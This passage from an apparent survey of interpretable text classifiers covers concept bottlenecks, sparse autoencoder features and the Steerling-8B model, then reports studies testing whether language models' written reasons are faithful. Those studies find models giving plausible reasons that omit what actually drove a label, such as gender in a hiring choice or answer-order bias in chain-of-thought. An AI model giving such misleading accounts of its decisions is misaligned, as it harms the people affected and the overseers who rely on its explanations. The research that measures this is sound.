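In *ClinStructor*, K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025) applied the approach to notes written when patients entered intensive care, to predict which patients would die. To choose the questions, they gave a large language model 1,000 notes, half of them about patients who had died. For each note, the model proposed 20 questions, each with a short name and an importance score between 0 and 1. The researchers merged proposals that shared a question or a name, added up the scores in each group, and kept the 50 highest-scoring groups. The questions covered topics such as age, medications, vital signs and past illnesses.

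The large model then answered all 50 questions for every patient, using only the note, and wrote "N/A" when the note did not contain the answer. Between 40% and 50% of the answers were "N/A", which leaves 25 to 30 of the 50 columns filled. The rows are therefore far less sparse than those of a bag of words.

In the last step, K and colleagues trained smaller language models to predict death from the questions and answers, and trained the same models on the full notes for comparison. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

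| Model that makes the prediction | 10 questions | 20 questions | 50 questions | Full notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.741 | 0.849 | 0.869 | 0.882 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.854 | 0.882 |

With 50 questions, Qwen misordered about 13 more pairs of patients per thousand than with the full notes. Llama misordered 28 more, and the smallest models around 40 more. A regulator would have to decide whether 0.869 is "similar" to 0.882 under Rudin's rule.

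However, these figures don't show how much accuracy a fully readable classifier would lose, because the last step was itself a language model with billions of parameters. K and colleagues say their method shows which features the prediction used but not how it used them. They suggest two remedies. One is to process each answer in a separate small network and add up the results, which makes each question's contribution visible. The other is to restrict the answers to numbers or categories and train a simple model on them, which they expect might need many more questions and lose accuracy.

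Free-text answers also weaken some of the control that the questions are meant to give. K and colleagues worry that a classifier trained on raw notes may use a patient's sex, or phrases that give away the outcome, such as "in critical condition". Leaving out questions about sex and prognosis does not keep that information out, because the question about mental status could get the answer "she is confused and in critical condition". A yes-or-no answer is much less likely to include such information.

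Some of the lost accuracy may not matter if it came from shortcuts in the full notes that would fail at another hospital. K and colleagues hope their standard format will transfer better between hospitals, but they tested it on a single database.

### Concept bottlenecks

ClinStructor chooses its questions and answers before it trains the classifier. A concept bottleneck puts both steps in one network, which Pang Wei Koh and others introduced for classification in 2020. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the general form:

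x → c → y, where c = φ(x) and y = ψ(c)

Here x is the text, c is a list of scores for named concepts, and y is the predicted label. The first part of the network, φ, scores the concepts. The second part, ψ, sees only those scores. In the simplest case it is a weighted sum:

score = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Suppose a restaurant review scores 0.9 for good food, 0.2 for good service and 0.5 for good value. If the weights are 2, 3 and 1 and b is −2, the total is 1.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 − 2 = 0.9, and the review counts as positive because the total is above zero. A reader who thinks the network's service score is too low can change it from 0.2 to 0.8, which raises the total by 1.8.

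The original design needs training examples labelled with the concepts as well as the final answer. Training penalises both wrong concept scores and wrong predictions. Labelling every concept by hand is expensive, so later versions for text have used language models. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) describes Text Bottleneck Models, a 2024 method in which GPT-4 supplies the concepts without human labels. K and colleagues object that this method is slow, because it repeatedly retrains the classifier and searches misclassified examples for new concepts, and that its developers tested it on only about 250 examples per dataset.

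*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* is about hate speech and replies that counter it. It replaces free-form descriptions with single adjectives, because language models are good at judging how well an adjective fits a text. This makes the list uniform, but a single adjective leaves a good deal to interpretation, so two people may disagree about whether a sarcastic post is "aggressive".

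### Leakage

A concept score can contain information that its name does not indicate, a problem known as leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a variable named "sports" that also encodes gender. In a CV classifier, it might score 0.9 for a man who captained a football team and 0.6 for a woman who did the same. With a weight of 10, sports would add nine points to his rating and six to hers. Her explanation would correctly show the six points, but neither she nor the recruiter would learn from it that a man with the same record got more.

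Leakage arises because training also rewards accurate predictions. If gender helps to predict past hiring decisions and no named concept covers it, small shifts in the "sports" score can carry information about gender to the last step. An accurate bottleneck may therefore rely on information that the concept names do not describe, so comparing accuracy alone can underestimate the accuracy lost through compression.

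One test is to correct the concept scores by hand and see whether the predictions improve. *Chat-CBM* (2025) reports that standard bottlenecks classified a collection of images accurately, but correcting their concepts had little effect, which suggests that the predictions depended on something else in the scores. Corrections did work in Chat-CBM, which passes the concepts to a language model for the final decision, but this makes the last step much harder to read than a weighted sum.

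Developers can also limit leakage during training. They can round every score to yes or no, which would give both football captains the same 1 for sports. Or they can train φ only on the concept labels, so the final predictions cannot influence the scores. Both remedies may lower accuracy, and neither helps if the concept labels are biased.

*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) uses no concept labels. The method attaches small networks to several layers of a transformer. These networks reduce each token's numbers to a short list of concept scores, filter the scores, and combine them over the whole text. The final classifier receives only the combined scores. The researchers name the concepts after training. They collect the phrases and example texts most typical of each concept, and use a language model to propose and check a name.

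On toxic comments, the classifier performed about as well as an ordinary ModernBERT. On GoEmotions, which requires detecting many overlapping emotions, it did worse than an unrestricted RoBERTa, especially on rare emotions. Training the transformer on the task before freezing it removed much of the gap. On AG News topics, Ranjbar and colleagues found their method competitive with other concept-based classifiers. How much compression hurts performance therefore depends on the task. A classifier can more easily use a few concepts to tell whether an article is about sport or business than to distinguish dozens of emotions, some of which have few training examples.

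Ranjbar and colleagues tested whether the classifier used its concepts by switching off those that most supported a prediction and, for comparison, the same number chosen at random. Switching off the supporting concepts had a larger effect. This is a fairly weak test, because they chose those concepts for their influence on the output. It also does not test the concepts' names, and Ranjbar and colleagues warn that a convincing name backed by weak evidence can mislead people about what the classifier has learned.

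### Features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also look for features in a language model that nobody trained to have any. Each of the numbers with which a transformer represents a token usually plays a part in many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites these numbers as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. If h is the original list and a is the long one, a common version computes

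a = max(0, Wh + b), then ĥ = Va + d

where W, V, b and d are numbers learned in training. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping few entries of a above zero. Each entry is a feature. To name one, a person or a language model reads the texts in which it is most active and describes what they have in common.

This gives a document thousands of columns, so a readable classifier still has to select a few. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports experiments on AG News with Gemma 2, a Google model from 2024. A linear classifier that used all 31,477 features was 90.42% accurate. AnyBottle selected about 94 features and reached 90.36%, and the difference is well within the variation between runs.

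With a smaller model, Gemma 3 1B, AnyBottle used only 30 features and was 70.50% accurate, compared with 88.25% for a linear classifier using all 9,710. Most of that gap probably arose because AnyBottle was imitating an existing classifier that was itself only about 70% accurate. Using fewer features also did not necessarily make them easier to interpret. On an automated measure of interpretability, where higher is better, the 94 features averaged 0.47 and the 30 features only 0.09.

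These features can also have low coverage. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a linear classifier on 32,768 features from GPT-2 Small to label sentences from film reviews. The classifier used about 1,400 of the features, but only 116 of those were active in at least 5% of the sentences. Its accuracy was 76.1%, and a small neural network using only those 116 reached 73.5%.

In 2026, they tested whether SHAP scores for these features matched their causal effects. They increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table shows how strongly each method's scores, averaged over 2,000 sentences, correlated with the measured effects of the 116 features.

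| Scores | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, neural network | 0.28 | −0.05 |

SHAP only weakly indicated which features mattered and did not reliably indicate whether they made "wonderful" or "awful" more likely. For the neural network, SHAP and the gradient methods agreed with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) much better than with the measured effects. This is further evidence that agreement between methods does not establish faithfulness.

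But the experiment is a less fair test of SHAP than it appears, because SHAP explained the classifier, while the researchers measured what GPT-2 did. SHAP's scores are exact for a linear classifier, so the mismatch there means that GPT-2 did not use the features as the classifier did, not that SHAP was wrong about the classifier. Someone refused a loan by the classifier would want the SHAP scores, while someone who wanted to know how GPT-2 works would need the interventions.

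The averaging also made it nearly impossible for SHAP to get the direction right. In the linear case, a feature's averaged score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activity in the test sentences and in 100 reference sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference and its sign are mostly due to chance. The scores for individual sentences are a fairer test. On 100 sentences, counting only active features, their correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural network, which is better than for the averaged scores but still poor. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested only one layer of one small model from 2019.

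Researchers who use sparse autoencoder features still need to check whether each name fits its feature and whether the model uses the feature as the name suggests. The set of features is also somewhat arbitrary. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites 2026 work in which autoencoders trained from different random starting values found different features, and random autoencoders did as well as trained ones on some standard tests.

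### A language model trained with named concepts

Guide Labs is a company that builds concepts into a language model during its original training. Its paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets two conditions for a faithful explanation. The first, agreement, requires the explanation's scores to predict how the output changes when someone changes the model's input or its concepts. If Δ is the observed change in the output and Δ̂ is the change implied by the scores, then |Δ − Δ̂| must be no larger than a stated tolerance. The second, validity, requires that training prepared the model for that kind of change.

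If an explanation gives "not" 55 points, masking "not" should lower the classifier's output by about 55 points. The classifier should also have seen masked words in training. An ordinary classifier may not have, even if its output drops by the expected amount, so Hase and colleagues trained classifiers on texts with missing words.

These conditions concern only the numbers, so an explanation can meet both and still suffer from leakage. Guide Labs therefore calls a model inherently interpretable only if the scored variables take part in computing the output, their descriptions are accurate, and the variables together account for at least a stated share of the prediction.

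To build a list of concepts, Guide Labs split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each passage with its topics, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags. The company grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts, each with a name and a description. It then trained another model to label all 11 billion passages in the training data with these concepts.

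The finished model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, so it learns by filling in masked tokens anywhere in a passage. Masking words therefore meets the validity condition, because the model has learned in training to treat the mask token as missing information.

Just before the output, Steerling-8B rewrites its internal numbers as the sum of three parts: the named concepts, about three times as many unnamed concepts, and a remainder. The final layer is linear, so the score of any possible output word is also an exact sum:

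score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Training penalises wrong concept labels and wrong words. It also penalises overlap between the named and unnamed concepts, so that the unnamed ones do not repeat the named ones. To limit leakage, Guide Labs at first often replaced the model's concept scores with the correct labels, then gradually stopped. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at each position.

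When Guide Labs added a concept to the model's internal state to steer what it wrote, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly they were added. The original training had included masked words but no added concepts, so Guide Labs included such additions in a later stage of training. On a scale from 0 to 2, the presence of the intended concept in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and writing quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Other changes in the same stage may have contributed, but a smaller experiment that isolated the new training also showed gains.

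After this stage, the named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the output scores, measured by the size of their contributions. This figure does not measure the named concepts' share alone. For example, if the named concepts contributed 2 points, the unnamed ones 5 and the remainder 1, the figure would be 7/8, or 87.5%, but the named concepts would account for only a quarter of the total.

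The names are reasonable but uneven. Guide Labs showed people the words most characteristic of 100 concepts. In 55% of responses, people recognised an idea in the words, and in 17% they found the words incoherent or noisy. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, people rated the language model's names slightly above those that other people had written for the same words.

It is harder to tell how much the design reduces accuracy. On seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, while six models of similar size averaged 57.8%. Those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so they should have done better anyway. The gap was wider among models trained further to follow instructions, with Steerling-8B averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks and five other models averaging 45.4%. Differences in the data used for that training may explain some of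 this.

Guide Labs made a cleaner comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept layer, using different amounts of computing power. It found that the layer had a small effect on how performance improved with computing power, and that the penalty did not grow with scale. Its measures of interpretability also improved in larger training runs. However, the smallest models are a weak basis for the trend because the list of concepts was the same length at every size. The concept layer therefore made up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but 4% of Steerling-8B.

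None of these benchmarks tests the classification of documents such as CVs or loan letters. The exact sum would still apply if the model answered "approve" or "refuse", because each answer is an output word with its own score. A lender could calculate how much a named concept such as "medical expenses" had added to the score for "refuse", but the sum would not explain why the transformer had found that concept in the letter. If the largest contribution came from an unnamed concept, the lender would know its exact size but would not know what reason to give in the notice.

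## Experiments on explanations that the classifier writes

Many organisations now classify text with general language models, such as GPT or Claude, without special training. A lender can paste in a loan letter and ask for "approve" or "refuse", with a reason. Given the letter "I was in hospital last spring and fell behind with my rent, but I promise to pay you back", the model might answer "refuse" and add that the writer recently missed rent payments and mentions no regular income.

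An explanation that the classifier writes seems to avoid the problem of dimension altogether. The reason contains two points, however large the vocabulary is, and the lender can ask for a single sentence or a full page. It includes a whole idea, missed rent, and also something missing from the letter.

The model still computes its label from thousands of numbers per token, and it writes the reason the way it writes any other text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that genuine introspection is unlikely, because the model has no access to information about how it made the prediction. The model was trained on many explanations of why people don't get loans, so it could probably write a plausible reason for this refusal whatever the cause was.

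### Reasons written before and after the label

A reason that the model writes after the label cannot have influenced the label, though it may still correctly describe what did. If the model writes the reason first, often called a chain of thought, it then computes the label from text that includes the reason, so the reason can change the label. A lender can also ask for only a list of the words that mattered, which resembles a feature attribution without scores.

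A model's explanation can be unfaithful even when the model writes it before the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on pairs of yes-or-no questions that differed only in the order of the things compared. The models often wrote reasoning that supported an answer they were already biased towards. This bias was partly detectable inside the models before they began the reasoning.

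### Inserting a word that changes the label

Suppose a researcher changes "I promise" to "I solemnly promise", and the label changes to "approve". The model's explanation is now that the illness was temporary and the writer intends to repay. "Solemnly" must have caused the change because it is the only new word. The explanation doesn't mention it, so it fails the test that Pepa Atanasova and others introduced in 2023.

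Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, ran this test on 75 models, using one dataset about whether one sentence follows from another and two about common sense. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs, 20,000 per dataset after discarding the 95% that sounded least natural. In one text, an older man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and the task is to decide whether it follows that the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B gave a 99.8% probability to the answer that the text leaves this open. When the word "greyish" was added to describe the building, the model gave a 93.8% probability to the answer that the man is outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it did not mention the colour.

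A model could pass this test every time by repeating the whole document as its reason. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count how often reasons mention insertions that made no difference. Their score is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to effects and 1 if they match perfectly. It combines reasons of five requested lengths, because a longer reason tends to mention more of the inserted words, whether or not they made a difference. Within each model family, larger models scored higher.

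A failure is good evidence that the reason left out something that affected the label, if the omission is real. The program only looks for the inserted word or a close variant, so it would count "the writer's earnest tone" as a failure to mention "solemnly". A high score is harder to interpret. On common-sense tasks, the reason people find plausible is often the one that leads to the right answer. Siegel and colleagues point out that a capable model could therefore score well by imitating human reasons. They warn that such tests may overestimate faithfulness in the cases people worry about most, such as a decision that depends on someone's race.

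### Deleting the words the model lists

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) adapts the deletion test to lists of words that a model writes to explain its own label. If the model lists "behind" and "rent" as its reasons for refusing the loan, the researcher replaces both words with a placeholder and submits the letter again. The explanation passes if the label changes.

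Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked two versions of Tulu 2, a model from 2023, to name only the most important word in each text. They used 5,000 texts per dataset and excluded answers that broke the instructions. They then trained the models to name the word whose removal lowered the label's probability most, and repeated the test. The table shows how often removing the named word changed the label.

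| Model | Tweets (sentiment) | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, before training | 12.0% | 19.9% | 24.8% |
| 7 billion parameters, after training | 30.0% | 45.7% | 19.9% |
| 13 billion parameters, before training | 14.0% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| 13 billion parameters, after training | 25.5% | 29.9% | 28.1% |

The rates before training understate how well the model did, because many texts have no single word that decides the label. Doi and colleagues removed each word in turn from a separate set of 1,000 tweets. Removing the most influential word changed the smaller model's label in only 34.2% of cases, compared with 12.4% for the word the model named. The model still did poorly, with a little over a third of the success rate of a near-perfect answer.

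Training helped in five of the six cases. Some of that gain may be specific to the test, since the training examples came from the same kind of deletion that the test uses. But models trained to name words also got better at editing texts to change the label, so they seem to have learned something more general.

A failed deletion test does not prove that the listed words were irrelevant. The refusal might remain after "behind" and "rent" are deleted because the hospital stay was enough on its own to cause it. Passing the test is also inconclusive, because a letter with gaps is an out-of-distribution input.

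More recent models still often cite concepts that did not influence their answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) examined the medical concepts that models cited when they answered clinical questions. Only 19.2% of the 156 symptoms had influenced the answer. Anatomy had the highest share of any category, at 31.8% of 170 concepts.

### Asking for an edit that changes the label

In the third test, the researcher asks the model for a counterfactual explanation of its own decision. The model might change the letter to "I was in hospital last spring but kept up with my rent, and I promise to pay you back." The researcher submits this version in a new conversation, and the explanation passes if the model answers "approve".

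The label a model gives its own edited text can depend on whether it still sees the earlier exchange. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models on up to 250 texts per label. On film-review sentences, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave the intended label to 92% of its edits in a new conversation, but to only 54% when it could still see the earlier exchange. For a Mistral model on financial tweets, the figure was 82% in a new conversation and 100% with the earlier exchange visible.

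*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* reports results from 2026 for ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models from 2024. The table shows how often edits written by six of these models changed the label.

| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 3% | 22% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 80% | 65% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 17% | 53% |
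| Qwen, 7 billion | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 94% | 94% |

The researchers also asked the models to list the decisive words first and then edit only those. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen on film reviews, this made the explanations more plausible, as the share of edits that fell on words people had marked as evidence rose from 42.5% to 60.2%. It also made them less faithful, because only 82% of edits changed the label, down from 92%.

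Even a successful edit may reveal little about the classifier. In one example from the study's prompts, the original text describes a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience", and the edited version calls it engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. This edit would change almost any classifier's label, and it doesn't show which of the three criticisms mattered.

Finding out whether a smaller edit would have been enough requires trying the smaller edits, and high-dimensional text allows a great many. Replacing one word of a 54-word letter with any of 50,000 others gives 2.7 million versions. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using tables with two to four columns, written out as sentences. Each table allowed fewer than 2,000 inputs, so they could run all seven models on every one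 and find the smallest change that worked.

When the task was to predict income from age and education, on average 97% of the models' edits changed the label, but the edits were usually larger than necessary. When the prompt asked for the smallest possible edit, only 36% changed the label, because most were too small. The models' edits to descriptions of houses were especially crude. To raise a predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, 46% of the time. An applicant given advice like that might greatly overestimate how much she needed to earn.

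### Influences the reasons leave out

Written reasons usually cite facts about a person, not individual words. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) therefore test them by changing facts. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and picked the woman in 74% of 100 trials. Its reasons mentioned skills, personality and age. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, the model picked the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its reasons still never mentioned gender.

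They also used 30 medical exam questions to measure how well the facts that models cited matched the facts that changed the models' answers. The correlation was 0.50 for GPT-3.5 and only 0.34 for the more capable GPT-4o, although with so few questions the difference could be due to chance. The method also relies on a second language model to change the facts, and that model sometimes makes mistakes.

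Such tests only find influences that someone thinks to look for. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search for influences on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Its method proposes possible influences, varies them, and reports those that shift decisions without appearing in the model's reasoning. According to Siegel and colleagues, work on these three tasks has found that gender, race, religion and how formally an applicant writes can affect decisions without being mentioned. A loan applicant could be refused because of her clumsy writing style and told that the reason was her rent.

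Comparing a classifier's stated reasons across similar texts can expose a bias. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four language models as hate-speech classifiers, all with a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on a standard test. Changing only the group that a sentence targeted could change both the label and the stated reason. An auditor who sees a classifier apply different standards to otherwise identical sentences has good grounds to investigate, even without knowing whether either reason is faithful.

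### Predicting the model from its reasons

An imperfect reason can still be informative. If a model labels a patient healthy and explains that he is young for heart disease, a reader might correctly expect a different label for an older man with the same test results. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this kind of simulatability, how well someone can predict the classifier's output on new inputs. They used 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets. Five other language models had to predict the label of the second case in each pair, with and without the reason for the first. The score is

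gain = (accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9/30, or 30% of the possible improvement. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's reasons helped. They also helped more than reasons written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This is some evidence that a model's reasons contain more than any competent writer would have guessed. However, between 5% and 15% of the reasons led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

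The cases were again table rows written out as sentences, and the two cases in each pair differed in at most two columns. Someone reading a loan letter has no such set of letters that differ only slightly from it, so the gains may not carry over to free text.

People may also benefit less from these explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4, a 2023 model, would answer follow-up versions of yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without the model's reasons and 63.4% with them. That is a difference of 14 correct answers out of about 700 predictions in each condition, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some people switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing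 on the model's next answer.

### Checking the label against the document

A moderator who wants to know whether a post breaks a rule may not need a faithful explanation. If the model writes that the post calls for violence, the moderator can check the post and restore it if it doesn't. For *Explain the Flag* (2026), people rated explanations of hate-speech labels in English, French and Greek. They gave explanations of wrong labels lower marks for content, although those explanations could still be fluent. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) found, without human raters, that explanations for correct and incorrect labels differed in how well they matched the evidence that a simple linear classifier picked out.

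This kind of check catches reasons that the document contradicts. It would not help the writer of the loan letter if the model had reacted to her style but cited her late rent, because she did fall behind with her rent.

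## Studies with people and trials on professional documents

A moderator can check a written reason against the post, but has to work out what highlighted words or scores mean. Some studies of how people use such explanations test whether they help people predict the classifier's labels. Others test whether they help people do a task of their own, such as deciding whether a review is favourable, and others ask which explanation people like. An explanation can do better on one of these measures without doing better on the other two.

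### Predicting the classifier on reviews and on a table

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) make the most direct comparison of text and tables. They recruited 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and collected over 2,100 predictions from them. The text was single sentences from film reviews, which an LSTM had labelled positive or negative. The tabular data were records of individuals, and a different neural network had predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year.

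In one test, students studied 16 examples with the classifier's labels and predicted its labels for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the labels again. In the other test, they saw the classifier's label for an input and predicted its label for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original and then with one. Students never saw explanations of the inputs they were tested on, so an explanation could not reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal also chose the inputs so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which kept students from succeeding by guessing the correct label.

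Besides LIME and Anchors, the students tried a prototype method, which shows the most similar stored example, and a decision-boundary method, which changes an input step by step until its label changes. A fifth explanation combined all four. Without explanations, students predicted 62.7% of the labels correctly on the reviews and 70.7% on the tabular data. The next table shows the change in accuracy once they had explanations, in percentage points with 95% margins of error.

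| Method | Film reviews | Income table |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 |
| Anchors | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 |
| All four combined | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 |

LIME's gain on the table was the only statistically significant one (p = .014). Its gain on the reviews could easily have been chance (p = .834). These two results do not establish that LIME helps people understand classifiers of tables more than classifiers of text.

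LIME's effect was 10.26 points larger on the table than on the reviews, but the study does not establish that LIME helps less on text. Different students used LIME on the reviews and on the table, so one can treat the effects as independent and combine their margins, which gives √(9.58² + 8.83²) = 13.0 points. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from about 3 points in favour of text to 23 points in favour of the table. LIME's success on the table is also less certain than it looks, because it was one of ten such comparisons. If no explanation had any effect, there would be about a 13% chance that at least one of ten independent comparisons would reach p = .014. The prototype method and the combined explanation also did slightly better on the reviews than on the table.

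There is still reason to expect a gap because single words have low coverage. Sixteen LIME explanations of five words each contain at most 80 different words, and a new review may include none of them.

Explanations can also fail on a small variation of the same text. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" favourable. Students then had to predict its label after "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" replaced "bittersweet", "rich" and "human". The classifier labelled the new version hostile. LIME listed all three original words, but with weights below 0.04 against a baseline of 0.91, so students had no reason to think that changing them would matter. The anchor was the single word "bittersweet", so its rule no longer applied once that word was replaced. Only seven of 13 answers were right after students saw the explanations.

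Hase and Bansal acknowledge that nobody would write "vibrant with devoid events" in a real review. Some students also found it hard to remember what they had learned from the explained examples. The number of features may matter even when the data isn't text. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of property prices in which people could predict the output of a linear model with two features but not of one with eight.

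More recent studies have not repeated the comparison between text and tables. The 2026 experiment with GPT-4's written reasons, described earlier, found a gain of only two points. *CoAX* (2026) examines how people interpret LIME and SHAP scores, but only on tables reduced to five columns. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that an explanation must reflect the model accurately and that this accuracy must then improve people's understanding. It tests the second step on artificial time series, not text.

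### Editing reviews to change the label

Predicting a label requires people to weigh all the evidence in a text, which is hard after seeing only a few examples. Arora and colleagues therefore added an easier test of what people had learned. They trained classifiers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which people do correctly only about 60% of the time. A linear classifier using TF-IDF weights was right on 87.8% of reviews and BERT on 89.8%.

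The 173 participants first guessed the classifier's label for a review. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence or change its label, and they could see the confidence after each edit. They had to preserve the guest's opinion of the hotel, so they could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not add a complaint about the staff. Participants practised on 20 reviews, which most groups saw with highlights, and took the test on ten others without highlights.

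Two groups working with BERT saw highlights from LIME or integrated gradients. For two others, the researchers trained a linear bag-of-words model to imitate BERT, using 13,700 more hotel reviews, and highlighted words according to its coefficients. One of these groups also saw a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each label. These are the 2021 results for BERT:

| Help during practice | Correct guesses | Labels changed in practice | Labels changed in the test |
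|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Highlights from the linear imitation | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| The same highlights and 40 listed words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

None of the explanations clearly improved people's guesses. Integrated gradients helped people edit reviews during practice, but not after the highlights were removed. LIME did not help in either phase. Only the group with the list of words did clearly better in the test, where it changed labels about 19 percentage points more often than the group without help (95% interval 11 to 27). The interval for the improvement from the linear highlights alone includes zero.

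The linear classifier gave a similar result. When participants could see its actual coefficients, they changed 36.7% of the labels during practice, compared with 8.2% without them. In the test, the figures were 16.0% and 15.0%. Arora and colleagues report that participants who saw the coefficients reduced the classifier's confidence by about three points more in the test. They call this difference significant, but their 95% interval, from −0.2 to 6.0, includes zero.

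The list of 40 words was probably so useful because people could insert words from it into almost any hotel review. About 18% of the insertions in the test included a listed word. The highlights from LIME and integrated gradients could not provide any words to add. When a list is used only to explain decisions, a listed word helps only if the document contains it. Martens and Provost needed a list of more than 2,000 words to explain half the decisions of their classifier of adult web pages.

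People paid attention to the highlights. Between 42% and 49% of their substitutions were among the top fifth of highlighted words, compared with the 20% expected from random editing. Edits to words highlighted by LIME reduced BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the linear imitation. LIME's poor result was therefore not due to people ignoring its highlights.

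### Doing a task with highlighted text

Most people who use a classifier at work want to get the right answer themselves, not to fool the classifier or predict its output. Zafar and colleagues, whose computational tests compared sentences with single words as units of explanation, also studied people doing this kind of task. In 2021, they asked workers on a crowdsourcing site to decide whether film reviews were favourable or whether Wikipedia articles were promotional. Some workers saw plain text. Others saw text with about 10% highlighted, as single words or whole sentences, based on an explanation of BERT's prediction.

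| | No highlights | Words highlighted | Sentences highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: accuracy | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews: average time | 2,111 s | 2,084 s | 2,104 s |
| Wikipedia: accuracy | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia: average time | 2,292 s | 3,134 s | 2,047 s |

On film reviews, people did best without any highlights. The differences between the three groups were statistically significant (p = .001). With about 700 answers per group, the seven-point drop with highlighted words is unlikely to be due to chance, but the three-point drop with highlighted sentences could be. The difference between highlighting words and highlighting sentences (p = .03) was not significant at the stricter threshold of .017 that Zafar and colleagues had set for comparing pairs of groups. Perhaps the highlighted words distracted people from the rest of the review.

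On Wikipedia, sentence highlights gave the highest accuracy, but the differences were not statistically significant, either among all three groups (p = .19) or between words and sentences (p = .10). Zafar and colleagues describe the improvement as significant, but their tests do not support this. People with sentence highlights took about a third less time than people with word highlights and about a tenth less than people with no highlights, though times varied widely within each group.

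Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose working out how much an explanation could possibly help before testing it on people. An explanation method computes its output from the document and the classifier's prediction, so it cannot add any information to them. They prove that an ideal reader, who already uses everything relevant in the document, gains nothing from the explanation. It can help only people who have missed something. The most that a person could gain is

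potential gain = R(X) − R(∅)

where R(X) is the ideal reader's average score with the document X, and R(∅) is the best average score anyone could get without reading it. Guo and colleagues then measure how much of this gain people already achieve without the explanation.

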